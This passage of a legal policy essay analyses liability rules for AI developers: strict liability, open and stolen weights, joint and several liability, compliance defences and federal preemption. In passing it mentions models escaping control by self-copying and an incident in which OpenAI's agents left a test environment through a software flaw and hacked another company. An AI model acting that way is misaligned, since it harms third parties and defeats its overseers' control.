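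The ARCH Act does not rule out this argument, although the institute clearly wants developers to pay for such crimes, since its main example of a catastrophe is a bioweapon. Explosives law offers some support for holding developers liable. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the owners of an explosives storehouse strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide their theft. The court reasoned that an explosion was the kind of harm that made storing explosives dangerous. A judge could reason the same way about a model that can help design pathogens, but stating the rule in the statute would be safer.

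Arnold proposes a federal law that would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Rhode Island bills, by contrast, would not make developers strictly liable for deliberate misuse.

Arnold's approach seems better for weapons of this kind. The threat of damages does little to deter a terrorist who already knows he is breaking the law, but a developer can test what its model knows about pathogens and make it refuse dangerous questions. Holding a developer liable because its model corrected the grammar in the terrorist's emails would be much harder to justify, though a court would probably find that contribution too minor for liability.

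### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. A person who downloads the weights can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that US courts would probably not hold the developer strictly liable once someone has done this.

Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from that model, or from models derived from it, for five years. A developer that released weights on 1 March 2027 could be liable for catastrophes until the end of February 2032. It would owe nothing under the Act for later catastrophes, even if the weights were still just as dangerous. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injuries.

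The word "foreseeable" brings back something like fault. Tsalidis drops negligence law's question of whether the developer took adequate precautions but keeps its question of what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. A developer could therefore be liable despite excellent precautions, but would not be liable for a danger that nobody could have expected it to foresee.

How strict the liability is depends on how precisely the developer must have been able to foresee the harm. Every leading AI company knows that somebody might remove a model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack. If that general knowledge is enough, the liability is close to strict. If the victims have to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular use, such as altering a crop disease, the trial will be about the developer's tests and internal warnings, as in a negligence case.

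The clause also seems to treat open models more leniently than closed ones, which run only on computers the developer controls or approves. Elsewhere, the Act makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, without mentioning foreseeability or five years. A court could apply that broader rule to open models too, but this would leave the open-weight clause with no purpose, and courts usually avoid such readings.

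Critics of liability for open models object that the developer cannot recall or monitor them after release. If a customer misuses a closed model, the developer can close the account or repair the safeguards, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. However, the developer knows this before it publishes, and strict liability would make it weigh the danger while it can still decide not to publish. Aguirre would not exempt open models from safety rules and would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

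The objection is more persuasive when it concerns money. A developer that gives a model away cannot raise the price to cover its liability, and most of the benefit goes to the researchers and businesses that download it. Strict liability might therefore end the free release of the most capable models, even some whose benefits exceed their risks. Aguirre doubts that losing these releases would make it much easier for a few companies to dominate AI. He points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives.

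In 2024, the Future of Life Institute favoured a rule based on fault. Developers of open models would have had to take all reasonable measures to prevent people from retraining the models for illegal purposes, and would have been liable for harm that resulted from failing to do so. This rule would be less burdensome for developers than strict liability. But if people can remove most safeguards, as Aguirre maintains, the public could be little safer even when a developer takes every reasonable measure.

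### Stolen models

Thieves can do as much with a model's weights as people who download them legally. Arnold cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, a week after the company announced the model, and Chinese efforts to steal technology from American companies.

Arnold suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of both stolen and openly released weights, or requiring them to keep weights secure. A liability rule covering only stolen weights would let a developer avoid liability by publishing its model before anyone stole it. Arnold acknowledged that open release is a major source of innovation and that even very careful security sometimes fails. Congress could therefore let developers apply for a safe harbour, or limit strict liability to the largest developers. At a minimum, Arnold wanted leading developers to have security duties that an expert agency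 could update.

The ARCH Act may create a mild version of the incentive that Arnold warned about. The open-weight clause, with its five-year limit and foreseeability requirement, would not apply to a stolen model, because theft is not a release. The developer could instead face the broader rule, which has neither restriction, and be worse off than a competitor that had given its model away. Hardly any company would publish its best product for that reason alone, but a company might publish an ageing model that no longer earned much. A legislature could remove the incentive by applying the same time limit and foreseeability test to stolen and released models.

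A model might also escape its developer's control by copying itself, without anyone stealing it. Arnold recommended strict liability for harm that follows such an escape, which the developer could not blame on a criminal.

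## Joint and several liability along the supply chain

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the law has to determine how much the victims can collect from each. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole award, though only once, from any one of the companies. They can pursue the richest company, which then has a right, called contribution, to recover from the others whatever it paid beyond its own share.

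### A $10 billion example

Suppose an AI system causes $10 billion in harm, and a court finds developers A, B and C responsible for 50%, 30% and 20% of it. A and C can pay any sum the court orders, but B has only $0.5 billion.

Under several-only liability, A owes $5 billion, B owes $3 billion and C owes $2 billion. B pays its $0.5 billion and goes bankrupt. The victims receive $7.5 billion and bear the other $2.5 billion themselves.

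Under joint and several liability, the victims can demand all $10 billion from A. After paying them, A seeks contribution of $2 billion from C and $3 billion from B. C pays in full and B pays the $0.5 billion it has, so A has spent $7.5 billion, 50% more than its $5 billion share. The law could instead make A and C split B's shortfall in proportion to their shares, 5 to 2. C would then owe A another $0.71 billion.

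| | Share of responsibility | Several-only | Joint and several, A covers the shortfall | Joint and several, A and C split the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | $5bn | $7.5bn | $6.79bn |
| B pays | 30% | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| C pays | 20% | $2bn | $2bn | $2.71bn |
| Victims receive | | $7.5bn | $10bn | $10bn |

If the law has no rule for splitting the shortfall, who bears it depends largely on whom the victims pursue. If they had collected everything from C, C would have recovered $5 billion from A and $0.5 billion from B, leaving it to pay $4.5 billion, more than twice its share.

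### The chain of development in the ARCH Act

Section 5(c) of the ARCH Act makes all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable for a catastrophe. Tsalidis defines the chain as the developers whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it derives from, contributed to the abilities or the setup that led to the harm. The chain includes the developer of the base model and any developer that did substantial further training or released the weights. It excludes developers whose contribution was too remote.

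A developer that has paid the victims can seek contribution from the other developers according to how much of the harm each one caused. The court must consider how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much each one contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function.

These factors may be hard to apply. Suppose A spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a model that understands virology but refuses to help with weapons. C, another frontier developer, retrains the model with 10²⁴ operations, and it stops refusing. A terrorist then uses it to start an epidemic. The attack required both the knowledge and the lack of refusals, so in a sense each developer caused all of it. A did more than 99% of the training, measured in operations, but C acted last and removed the safeguard. The Act does not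 rank its factors, so a court could justify almost any split. The factors also leave out carelessness, so if C had ignored warnings from its own staff, A could not directly use that to make C pay more.

The ARCH Act has no rule for the share of a developer that cannot pay. A court could hold that C never owes more than its own share. If the victims had collected from A, A would then bear all of B's shortfall. The court could instead borrow a rule from the state's general law on contribution. Legislators should settle the matter with one sentence, since $2.5 billion depends on it in the example.

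In many cases, though, section 5(c) will make no difference, because only frontier developers count and most chains will probably have just one.

### Bills that include deployers

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, covers more companies and sets no minimum level of harm. It makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, but only if the victims prove that the model was defective. Tsalidis would have courts divide the cost according to causation and timing, as in the ARCH Act, as well as how far each company's decisions contributed to the defect and how much it could learn about the model's risks. A hospital that never saw the developer's test results should therefore end up paying a small share.

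That protects the hospital only if the developer can pay. Suppose a defective model recommends the wrong drug doses and causes $50 million in harm, and the court assigns 90% to the developer and 10% to the hospital. If the developer is bankrupt and has no assets left, the hospital could owe all $50 million instead of $5 million. The hospital could argue that it owes only its own share, because the bill makes each party liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause (a sufficiently direct cause) of the harm. A court would probably reject that argument, because the bill's right to contribution would have little purpose if every company owed only its own share.

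*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 summary of the bill, says that only frontier developers would be liable, but it also lists distributors and deployers among the companies that could be jointly liable. The bill plainly includes distributors and deployers.

The March 2026 discussion draft of Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act has a joint liability clause that seems to contradict itself. When the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, the clause makes each of them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". But a company that owes only its own portion is severally liable, and calling it jointly liable adds nothing. The clause comes from Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, which uses the same words.

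The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads Blackburn's clause as ordinary joint and several liability. A court might agree, since the drafters presumably meant the phrase to have some effect. But read literally, the clause would leave victims to bear a bankrupt deployer's share of the loss. If a deployer with no money was responsible for 40% of a $20 million loss, the victims would recover only $12 million. They would be better protected if the developer were bankrupt instead, because both bills let a court make the deployer pay in the developer's place.

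### Arguments for joint and several liability

Victims rarely know much about an AI supply chain. They may recognize the company whose name is on the product, but not the one that trained the base model or the one that weakened its safeguards. Under several-only liability, a defendant can reduce what it owes by blaming a company that is not in court, and the victims then have to find that company and sue it too. Joint and several liability lets victims collect from one company, and the companies, which have the records, can argue afterwards about how much each owes.

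Another argument is about who should bear the loss when a company goes bankrupt. In the $10 billion example, either the victims or A and C must cover the $2.5 billion that B can't pay. The victims had no say in B's involvement, while A and C may have licensed a model to B or built on B's work in the hope of profit.

Joint liability also gives companies a reason to check on one another. A might refuse to license its model to B unless B bought insurance or let A inspect its safety tests. A could also pay for precautions at another company. Suppose C could run a $25 million test that would cut the chance of the $10 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. The test would prevent $30 million in expected harm, so society would gain from it. Under several-only liability, A and C together would save only $21 million in expected payments, so they would not run it. Under joint and several liability,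 if they split B's shortfall, they would save $28.5 million. C's part of that saving would be only about $8 million, so A would have to pay most of the test's cost.

This works only if the companies can make a deal. A developer that has published its weights may not know who is retraining them. A firm building on another company's model can choose its supplier but may learn little about how that supplier trained the model.

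### Arguments against

The most common objection is that the richest company pays for what others did. A's bill in the example rises by about a third, which it might accept as a cost of working with B. But suppose A was responsible for only 5% of the harm and B, which has no money, for 95%. A would pay the full $10 billion, though its own share was $0.5 billion. Many US states have restricted joint and several liability because of cases like this, for instance to defendants responsible for more than half of the harm. That protects minor contributors, but victims don't receive the main culprit's share of the damages when it is bankrupt.

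B has too little reason to be careful under either joint or several-only liability, since it can lose no more than $0.5 billion however large the disaster. Critics worry that joint liability will make small firms careless at a rich company's expense, but it does not make B's own incentives worse, and it gives A a reason to supervise B. The critics' concern about competition is stronger, because customers may be more willing to buy from a company with no money if they know that a rich one will cover its debts. This gives B a kind of free insurance.

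The rule could also discourage cooperation that would make AI safer. Suppose a wealthy developer offers to retrain a struggling rival's model so that it refuses dangerous requests. If the model later contributes to a catastrophe, the victims' lawyers could argue that the retraining put the wealthy developer in the chain of development. The developer might defeat that argument, because the ARCH Act covers only work that contributed to the abilities or setup behind the harm, but its lawyers might still advise it not to help. Legislators could avoid this by exempting work whose only purpose was to reduce risk.

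Joint and several liability would discourage open release for a similar reason. A developer that publishes a model's weights could owe the whole award for a disaster that another company's changes helped to cause, even if that company has no money to contribute. The developer cannot check the finances of everyone who downloads the model.

### Hazardous waste

The United States imposes joint and several liability along a chain of companies under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or Superfund), which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. Bowers (2025) explained to a Senate committee in *Examining the Future of PFAS Cleanup and Disposal Policy* that the liability is strict, retroactive, and joint and several. It covers a site's current owners and operators, those who ran it when the waste was dumped, and companies that arranged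 for the disposal or transported the waste there. A company that pays for a cleanup can seek contribution from the others, and courts divide the cost by whatever factors they consider fair.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the Superfund law has raised about $52.5 billion since 1980, counting both commitments to investigate and clean up sites and repayments of the agency's own costs. Joint liability accounts for only part of this total, because many companies would have been responsible under strict and retroactive liability alone.

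Chang and Sigman (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases*, tried to isolate the effect of joint liability by comparing sites with one defendant, where joint liability changes nothing, to sites with several. The government recovered an average of 32% of its costs at sites with one defendant and 66% at sites with more. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as larger sites involving richer companies, but economic theory predicts that joint liability increases recovery.

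Joint and several liability lets the government recover all its costs even when one responsible company is bankrupt, if another can pay. It also means the government has to win against only one defendant. Suppose two companies are equally responsible, and the government has a 60% chance of proving its case against each, independently of the other. Under several-only liability, it can expect to recover 60% of its costs. Under joint and several liability, it recovers everything unless it loses both cases. The chance of that is 16%, so it can expect to recover 84%.

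Settlements can raise the total further. Suppose two equally responsible companies face a $100 million claim with a 50% chance of succeeding against both. Each expects to lose $25 million at trial. If one settles for $25 million, CERCLA subtracts only that sum from the claim and protects the company from contribution suits. The other company faces the remaining $75 million alone and expects to lose $37.5 million, so it would settle for that amount. The government gets $62.5 million for a claim worth $50 million at trial, and each company has a reason to settle first. The ARCH Act has no rule on settlements, so the effect on AI developers would depend on state law.

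But disputes have used up much of the money. Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, reported that private companies had spent about $11.3 billion on Superfund sites through 1991, and that 36% of it, or roughly $4 billion, went to transaction costs rather than cleanup. Transaction costs made up 32% of spending by the liable companies and, in the late 1980s, 88% of spending by insurers, because insurers spent most of their money disputing whether their policies covered the cleanup. Dixon expected transaction costs to fall to between 23% and 31% of private spending by the time the cleanups were finished. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put them at 27% of all Superfund spending, public and private.

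Small contributors could fare especially badly. According to ACUS's *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992), a company responsible for a small part of a cleanup might spend several times its share on legal fees and other transaction costs. In 1986, Congress made it easier for such companies to settle early, but Bodine complained in recent testimony to Congress that Superfund still draws in parties with little or no responsibility for the contamination. Bowers noted that even if the government decides not to pursue a farmer or a fire department, another liable party may sue them for contribution.

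There is evidence that the rule also deters useful deals. When the owner of a contaminated site sells it, the seller often remains liable and the buyer becomes liable as well. Chang and Sigman expect the government to recover more in total when there are more defendants, so the sale leaves the buyer and seller worse off together, and a lower price cannot fully solve this. In 2002 Congress exempted buyers who meet certain conditions. A similar problem could arise when one frontier developer licenses a model to another, since the licence may add a second rich defendant to the chain.

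AI cases under the ARCH Act should be cheaper to resolve than the worst Superfund cases. Half of the sites in Chang and Sigman's data had three defendants or fewer, but a few with very many raised the average to almost 18. Companies were also arguing about waste dumped decades earlier, often without records. A chain of two or three frontier developers with detailed training logs would have less to argue about. The institute's product liability bill could involve many more defendants if hundreds of companies had deployed the same defective model.

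Several-only liability would not have eliminated Superfund's legal costs. Dixon's figures include the cost of disputes over how clean a site had to be, as well as the insurers' disputes. The government would also have had to prove each company's share before it could collect, so some of the arguments over shares would just have happened earlier.

### How much pooling can add

Joint and several liability helps victims only to the extent that other companies in the supply chain can pay. Weil points out that pooling defendants raises the largest harm they can pay for by less than a factor of ten. If a developer could pay $100 billion and the rest of its chain could pay another $200 billion, victims could collect up to $300 billion, three times what the developer could pay alone. If an AI-assisted pandemic caused $10 trillion in harm, 97% of the losses would still be unpaid. Raising the limit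 tenfold would require nine other companies in the chain, each able to pay as much as the developer. An industry-wide fund could also draw on companies that had nothing to do with the model.

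## Whether complying with regulation is a defence

If the law excuses developers that complied with safety rules, victims collect nothing. The ARCH Act would not allow compliance as a defence. Other proposals would hold compliant developers liable only if they were at fault, grant them immunity in exchange for disclosure, or let federal law bar claims under state law.

### What obedience proves under existing law

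In a US negligence case, breaking a safety statute usually counts as carelessness in itself, but obeying one is only evidence of care. A jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Suppose a law requires a warning sign at every railway crossing, and a railway puts up only the sign at a crossing where a bend hides trains until the last second. A jury could find the railway negligent for not adding lights. Courts treat safety statutes as minimum standards because legislators cannot anticipate the conditions at every crossing. Courts take much the same approach to claims that a product's design is defective.

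Complying with regulation is generally no defence under strict liability, because a defendant is liable even if it took all the care the law required. US courts recognize a narrow exception for companies that the law obliges to carry on a dangerous activity, such as a railway that has to accept explosives as freight.

Tsalidis follows the general rule in the ARCH Act. According to the bill's findings, liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies regardless of "compliance with industry practice", and its main clause makes developers liable without regard to fault. Neither passage mentions government regulation, but a court would almost certainly treat compliance with regulation the same way. It is less clear whether the railway exception would apply. If a regulator ordered a developer to test a model's hacking skill and the agents escaped, the developer might argue that the law had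 obliged it to run the test. A legislature could settle both points by adding a sentence to the bill.

### A precaution the regulator does not know about

Suppose a regulator requires a set of safety measures that cut the expected harm from an AI system to $200 million. The developer's engineers know of another precaution that nobody outside the company has heard of. It would cost $30 million and cut the expected harm by $80 million, to $120 million, so society would be $50 million better off if the developer took it.

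| Rule for a developer that obeys the regulations | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with the precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no compliance defence | $200m | $150m | Yes |
| Full compliance defence | $0 | $30m | No |
| Developer pays half the damages | $100m | $90m | Yes |

With no defence, the developer saves $50 million by taking the precaution. With a full defence, it owes nothing either way, so the precaution only costs it money. The victims then bear $200 million in expected harm without compensation, instead of being compensated for $120 million.

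The regulator cannot require a precaution it does not know about, and the developer has little reason to mention it, because telling the regulator would probably lead to a new rule that costs the developer $30 million. The developer would welcome that only if the rule hurt its rivals more.

If compliance is only evidence of care, as in an ordinary negligence case, whether the developer takes the precaution depends on how likely it thinks a court is to find out about it. Assuming the developer would then have to pay for the harm the precaution would have prevented, an expected $80 million, it would take the precaution only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 37.5%.

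The last row of the table shows a compromise in which obeying the regulations halves the damages. Half the damages is enough to make the precaution worthwhile here, as is any share above 37.5%. As with any partial award, though, no legislature would know the right share.

A full defence could have protected OpenAI in July. If a regulation had required an isolated environment for hacking tests, and OpenAI's environment had met the standard, Hugging Face would have had no claim, regardless of what OpenAI's staff had learned from the alert of 5 July.

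### Arguments for a defence

Companies value a compliance defence partly because it helps them plan. A developer can estimate the cost of following a written rule but can hardly predict how a jury seven years from now will judge today's engineering. Strict liability removes that uncertainty because the jury no longer judges the engineering, but the developer still does not know how much harm it will have to pay for.

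A defence also protects companies from court errors. Suppose a developer takes every worthwhile precaution, including the $30 million one, which leaves $120 million in expected harm. If courts would wrongly find it negligent after 30% of accidents, it expects to pay $36 million in damages. It might then spend $25 million on paperwork that prevents no accidents but lowers the error rate to 5%, which would cut its expected damages to $6 million. That spending is a waste for society, and a clear compliance defence would make it unnecessary.

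This is a good argument for a compliance defence in negligence cases. It is much weaker under strict liability, where the developer owes the $120 million however careful it was and gains nothing by documenting its care. Courts could still make mistakes about causation or the size of the loss, but the defence is an odd remedy for those mistakes because it would also defeat claims that courts would have decided correctly.

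A defence can also encourage developers to accept oversight. A developer facing $200 million in expected damages would pay $15 million for an audit that let it return to fault-based liability. This works only if the default is harsher than fault. Most American developers already face fault-based liability, so a state that offered it as a reward today would give them little incentive to accept oversight.

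Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) also compares liability with regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace. Advanced AI fits both descriptions, which suggests using liability and regulation together.

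Shavell reached the same general conclusion. Regulation would set a minimum, and liability would give companies that pose unusual risks a reason to exceed it. He opposed a full compliance defence because companies would then do no more than the regulator required. But he thought that breaking a rule should not automatically make a company negligent, since the rule may be too strict for a company whose activity poses little risk.

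In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, from the same year, Shavell found that the best regulatory minimum is lower when liability supplements it than when regulation works alone. A legislature can therefore regulate more lightly if it keeps liability in place than if it makes compliance a full defence. This partly answers developers who object that they would pay twice, once for the required measures and again for the harm that remains.

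### Safety cases

Aguirre's plan includes safe harbours that return a developer from strict liability to fault-based liability. To qualify for one, the developer must prepare a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system's risk stays below a stated level. A government agency, or an auditor with credentials from one, must then approve the safety case.

The simplest safe harbour is for systems that use little computing power. Aguirre would ask only for credible estimates of the total computation used in training and the highest rate at which the system runs. The limits would be at least ten times lower than the hard caps he proposes for all AI, so at most 10²⁶ operations for training and 10¹⁹ operations per second when running.

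A large, general and autonomous system would need the safe harbour for AI that is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. The developer would have to supply a mathematical proof or a risk analysis showing that the expected harm is negligible. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers in other safety-critical industries provide. The system in the example would not qualify, because its expected harm of $200 million is not negligible. Its developer would remain strictly liable and would therefore take the $30 million precaution.

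The plan later comes closer to a compliance defence. Aguirre thinks lawmakers can impose liability quickly while they work on regulation, and once the regulation is in place, obeying it "can become the safe harbor". Whether the $30 million problem then returns depends on how strict the regulation is. Under the rules he proposes, developers would need the authorities to approve a safety and security plan before training a highly autonomous, general and capable system. Before release, they would need a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level, and a kill switch that cannot be removed. If a system met a demanding version of this standard, a further precaution could prevent little additional harm.

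The danger is that legislators adopt the safe harbour without the strict rules. A developer could then escape strict liability by publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents, even if the plan was inadequate.

An approved safety case can also be wrong. Before July, OpenAI might have persuaded an auditor that its agents could not leave the test environment, since nobody knew about the software flaw they later used. Hugging Face would then have had to prove negligence. The safety case could have helped Hugging Face do so by recording the assumptions OpenAI was relying on, since the alerts of 27 June and 5 July might have shown that some of those assumptions no longer held. Aguirre does not specify whether a developer keeps its safe harbour after learning that its argument has failed. A statute should remove the safe harbour at that point, because otherwise the developer could continue with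 a system it no longer had good reason to consider safe.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would reward transparency instead. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the bill in June 2025. It would make developers immune from civil liability for their AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

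To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the system's training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also clearly document the system's known failures for professionals.

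The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and said professionals would still have to check the system's output and take responsibility for their advice.

Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI system whose model card warns that it sometimes miscalculates children's doses. The doctor accepts a wrong dose without checking, and a child is injured. The family can sue the doctor but not the developer. That is reasonable if the doctor could easily have caught the mistake. But if the developer could have fixed the fault at little cost, the immunity removes much of its reason to do so. The family might argue that leaving a known fault in place was reckless, though the developer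 would point to its warning as evidence that it took the risk seriously.

If the system makes a mistake that even a careful doctor would miss, the patient may have no claim against anyone, because the developer is immune and the doctor was not negligent.

The bill also gives developers time to update their documents. A developer that discovers a serious new fault on 1 March has until 31 March to disclose it. It loses its immunity only for harm that happens after the deadline and results from the missing update. A patient injured on 20 March would therefore usually have no claim, even though the developer knew about the fault and had not yet warned the doctor.

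The exchange makes the most sense for systems that advise a professional who makes the final decision. It suits autonomous agents poorly, because a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The bill would not have affected Hugging Face's position, because OpenAI's agents were not helping a professional serve a client.

The RISE Act would have taken effect in December 2025, but Congress did not pass it. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

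### The European Union's narrower defences

The European Union takes a middle course in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and treats its developer as the manufacturer. Victims still have to prove a defect, as in US product liability.

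According to a European Parliament summary, courts will presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. They can also relax the burden of proof if the victim faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage, which could easily happen with a complex AI system.

Obeying safety rules helps the manufacturer much less. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements, which essentially means that the law forced it to make the product that way. Suppose a law requires warehouse robots to stop instantly when a sensor fails, and a sudden stop throws a worker off a platform. The manufacturer could use the defence, because it had no lawful way to build a robot that slowed down gently. But if the law only requires 1,000 safety tests,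 and a robot passes them all before injuring somebody in a situation nobody tested, the law did not cause the defect and the manufacturer cannot use the defence.

Under this distinction, the developer could not blame the regulations for the absence of the $30 million precaution, because no regulation stopped it from taking that precaution. The victims would still need to show that the system was defective without it, unless a presumption of defectiveness applied.

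The directive has another defence, called the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence, that could matter more for AI. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance if science could have revealed the defect. A developer that keeps updating its model also stays responsible for defects that become discoverable later.

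AI developers will probably invoke this defence often. A developer might argue that nobody could have discovered in advance that its agent would respond to an impossible task by hacking a stranger. Victims could reply that researchers already knew agents sometimes do such things. The outcome may depend on whether a court describes the defect as a general tendency to break into computers or as a particular chain of decisions.

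Member states can remove the state-of-the-art defence. They may keep existing national rules that deny it, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. New rules must target specific kinds of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the government must notify the European Commission of them. A country could therefore make developers of autonomous agents liable even for undiscoverable defects, which would bring its law much closer to strict liability.

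The directive would still not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover property or data used for professional purposes.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped some victims whom this one leaves out. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and it withdrew it later that year. Claims outside the product liability rules therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

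### Federal law that overrides state claims

In the United States, Congress could give developers a much broader defence by overriding state law (preemption). Tort law is mostly state law, so a federal statute can eliminate victims' claims without providing any other compensation.

In cases about medical products, whether regulatory approval bars a claim has depended heavily on the statute's wording. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court rejected the patient's negligence and strict liability claims because federal regulators had approved the device and the medical device statute contained a preemption clause. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, the court upheld an award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after a drug injection. The same agency had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription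 drugs.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws in general. The main attempts to override them had come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

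The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act could have tested part of this dispute, but the state replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

A state that passed the ARCH Act might well face a similar lawsuit. The administration has promised not to give developers a federal liability shield, but its officials made that promise while praising existing liability law, and it may not extend to a new strict-liability statute for AI companies.

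Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act was narrower. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that it went to House committees on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, while preserving "generally applicable laws".

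Ordinary negligence claims would have survived under the exception for generally applicable law. The ARCH Act singles out AI developers, so it could not rely on that exception. It would probably have survived anyway, because making developers pay for a catastrophe does not require them to publish, audit or report anything.

Senator Blackburn's March draft is less clear on this point. Barnes & Thornburg noted that its savings clause protects "a body of common law", which would include negligence, but that some other provisions would override conflicting state laws. A developer could argue that a state's strict-liability statute conflicts with the draft's own liability rules.

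A draft under negotiation in the Senate in September could have gone further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan to override state AI laws and give developers a federal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text. If they included state tort claims in the override and let only the government enforce the new duty, victims would lose their existing rights without gaining new ones.

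Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent a letter urging the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. Trahan adopted this approach in her revised FRONTIER Act of 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would preserve state laws that are more protective than it is and override weaker ones, but asks who would decide which laws are more protective. A strict-liability statute should count as more protective if the test is how well the law protects victims. Developers might argue that such a statute protects the public less because it discourages useful systems.

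*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that there were three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December, and that none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a compliance defence based on it would reward developers mostly for paperwork and audits. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would combine government safety standards with liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties. This resembles the combination Shavell recommended, provided meeting the standards does not remove the liability.

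Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a broad federal override less likely. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the administration wants light regulation and could veto any AI bill. Until a bill passes or a court accepts one of the administration's arguments, states can still enact strict liability and decide whether obeying the rules is a defence.

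## Harms larger than a developer can pay or insure

Even if a statute makes a developer pay for every harm and allows no defences, the developer can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion plans to release a system that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer would be bankrupt after paying the first $200 billion, so it expects to pay only $200 million.

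A safety measure costing $300 million would halve the risk and prevent $500 million in expected harm, for a net benefit to society of $200 million. The developer would save only $100 million in expected damages, so it would not buy the measure.

### The judgment-proof problem

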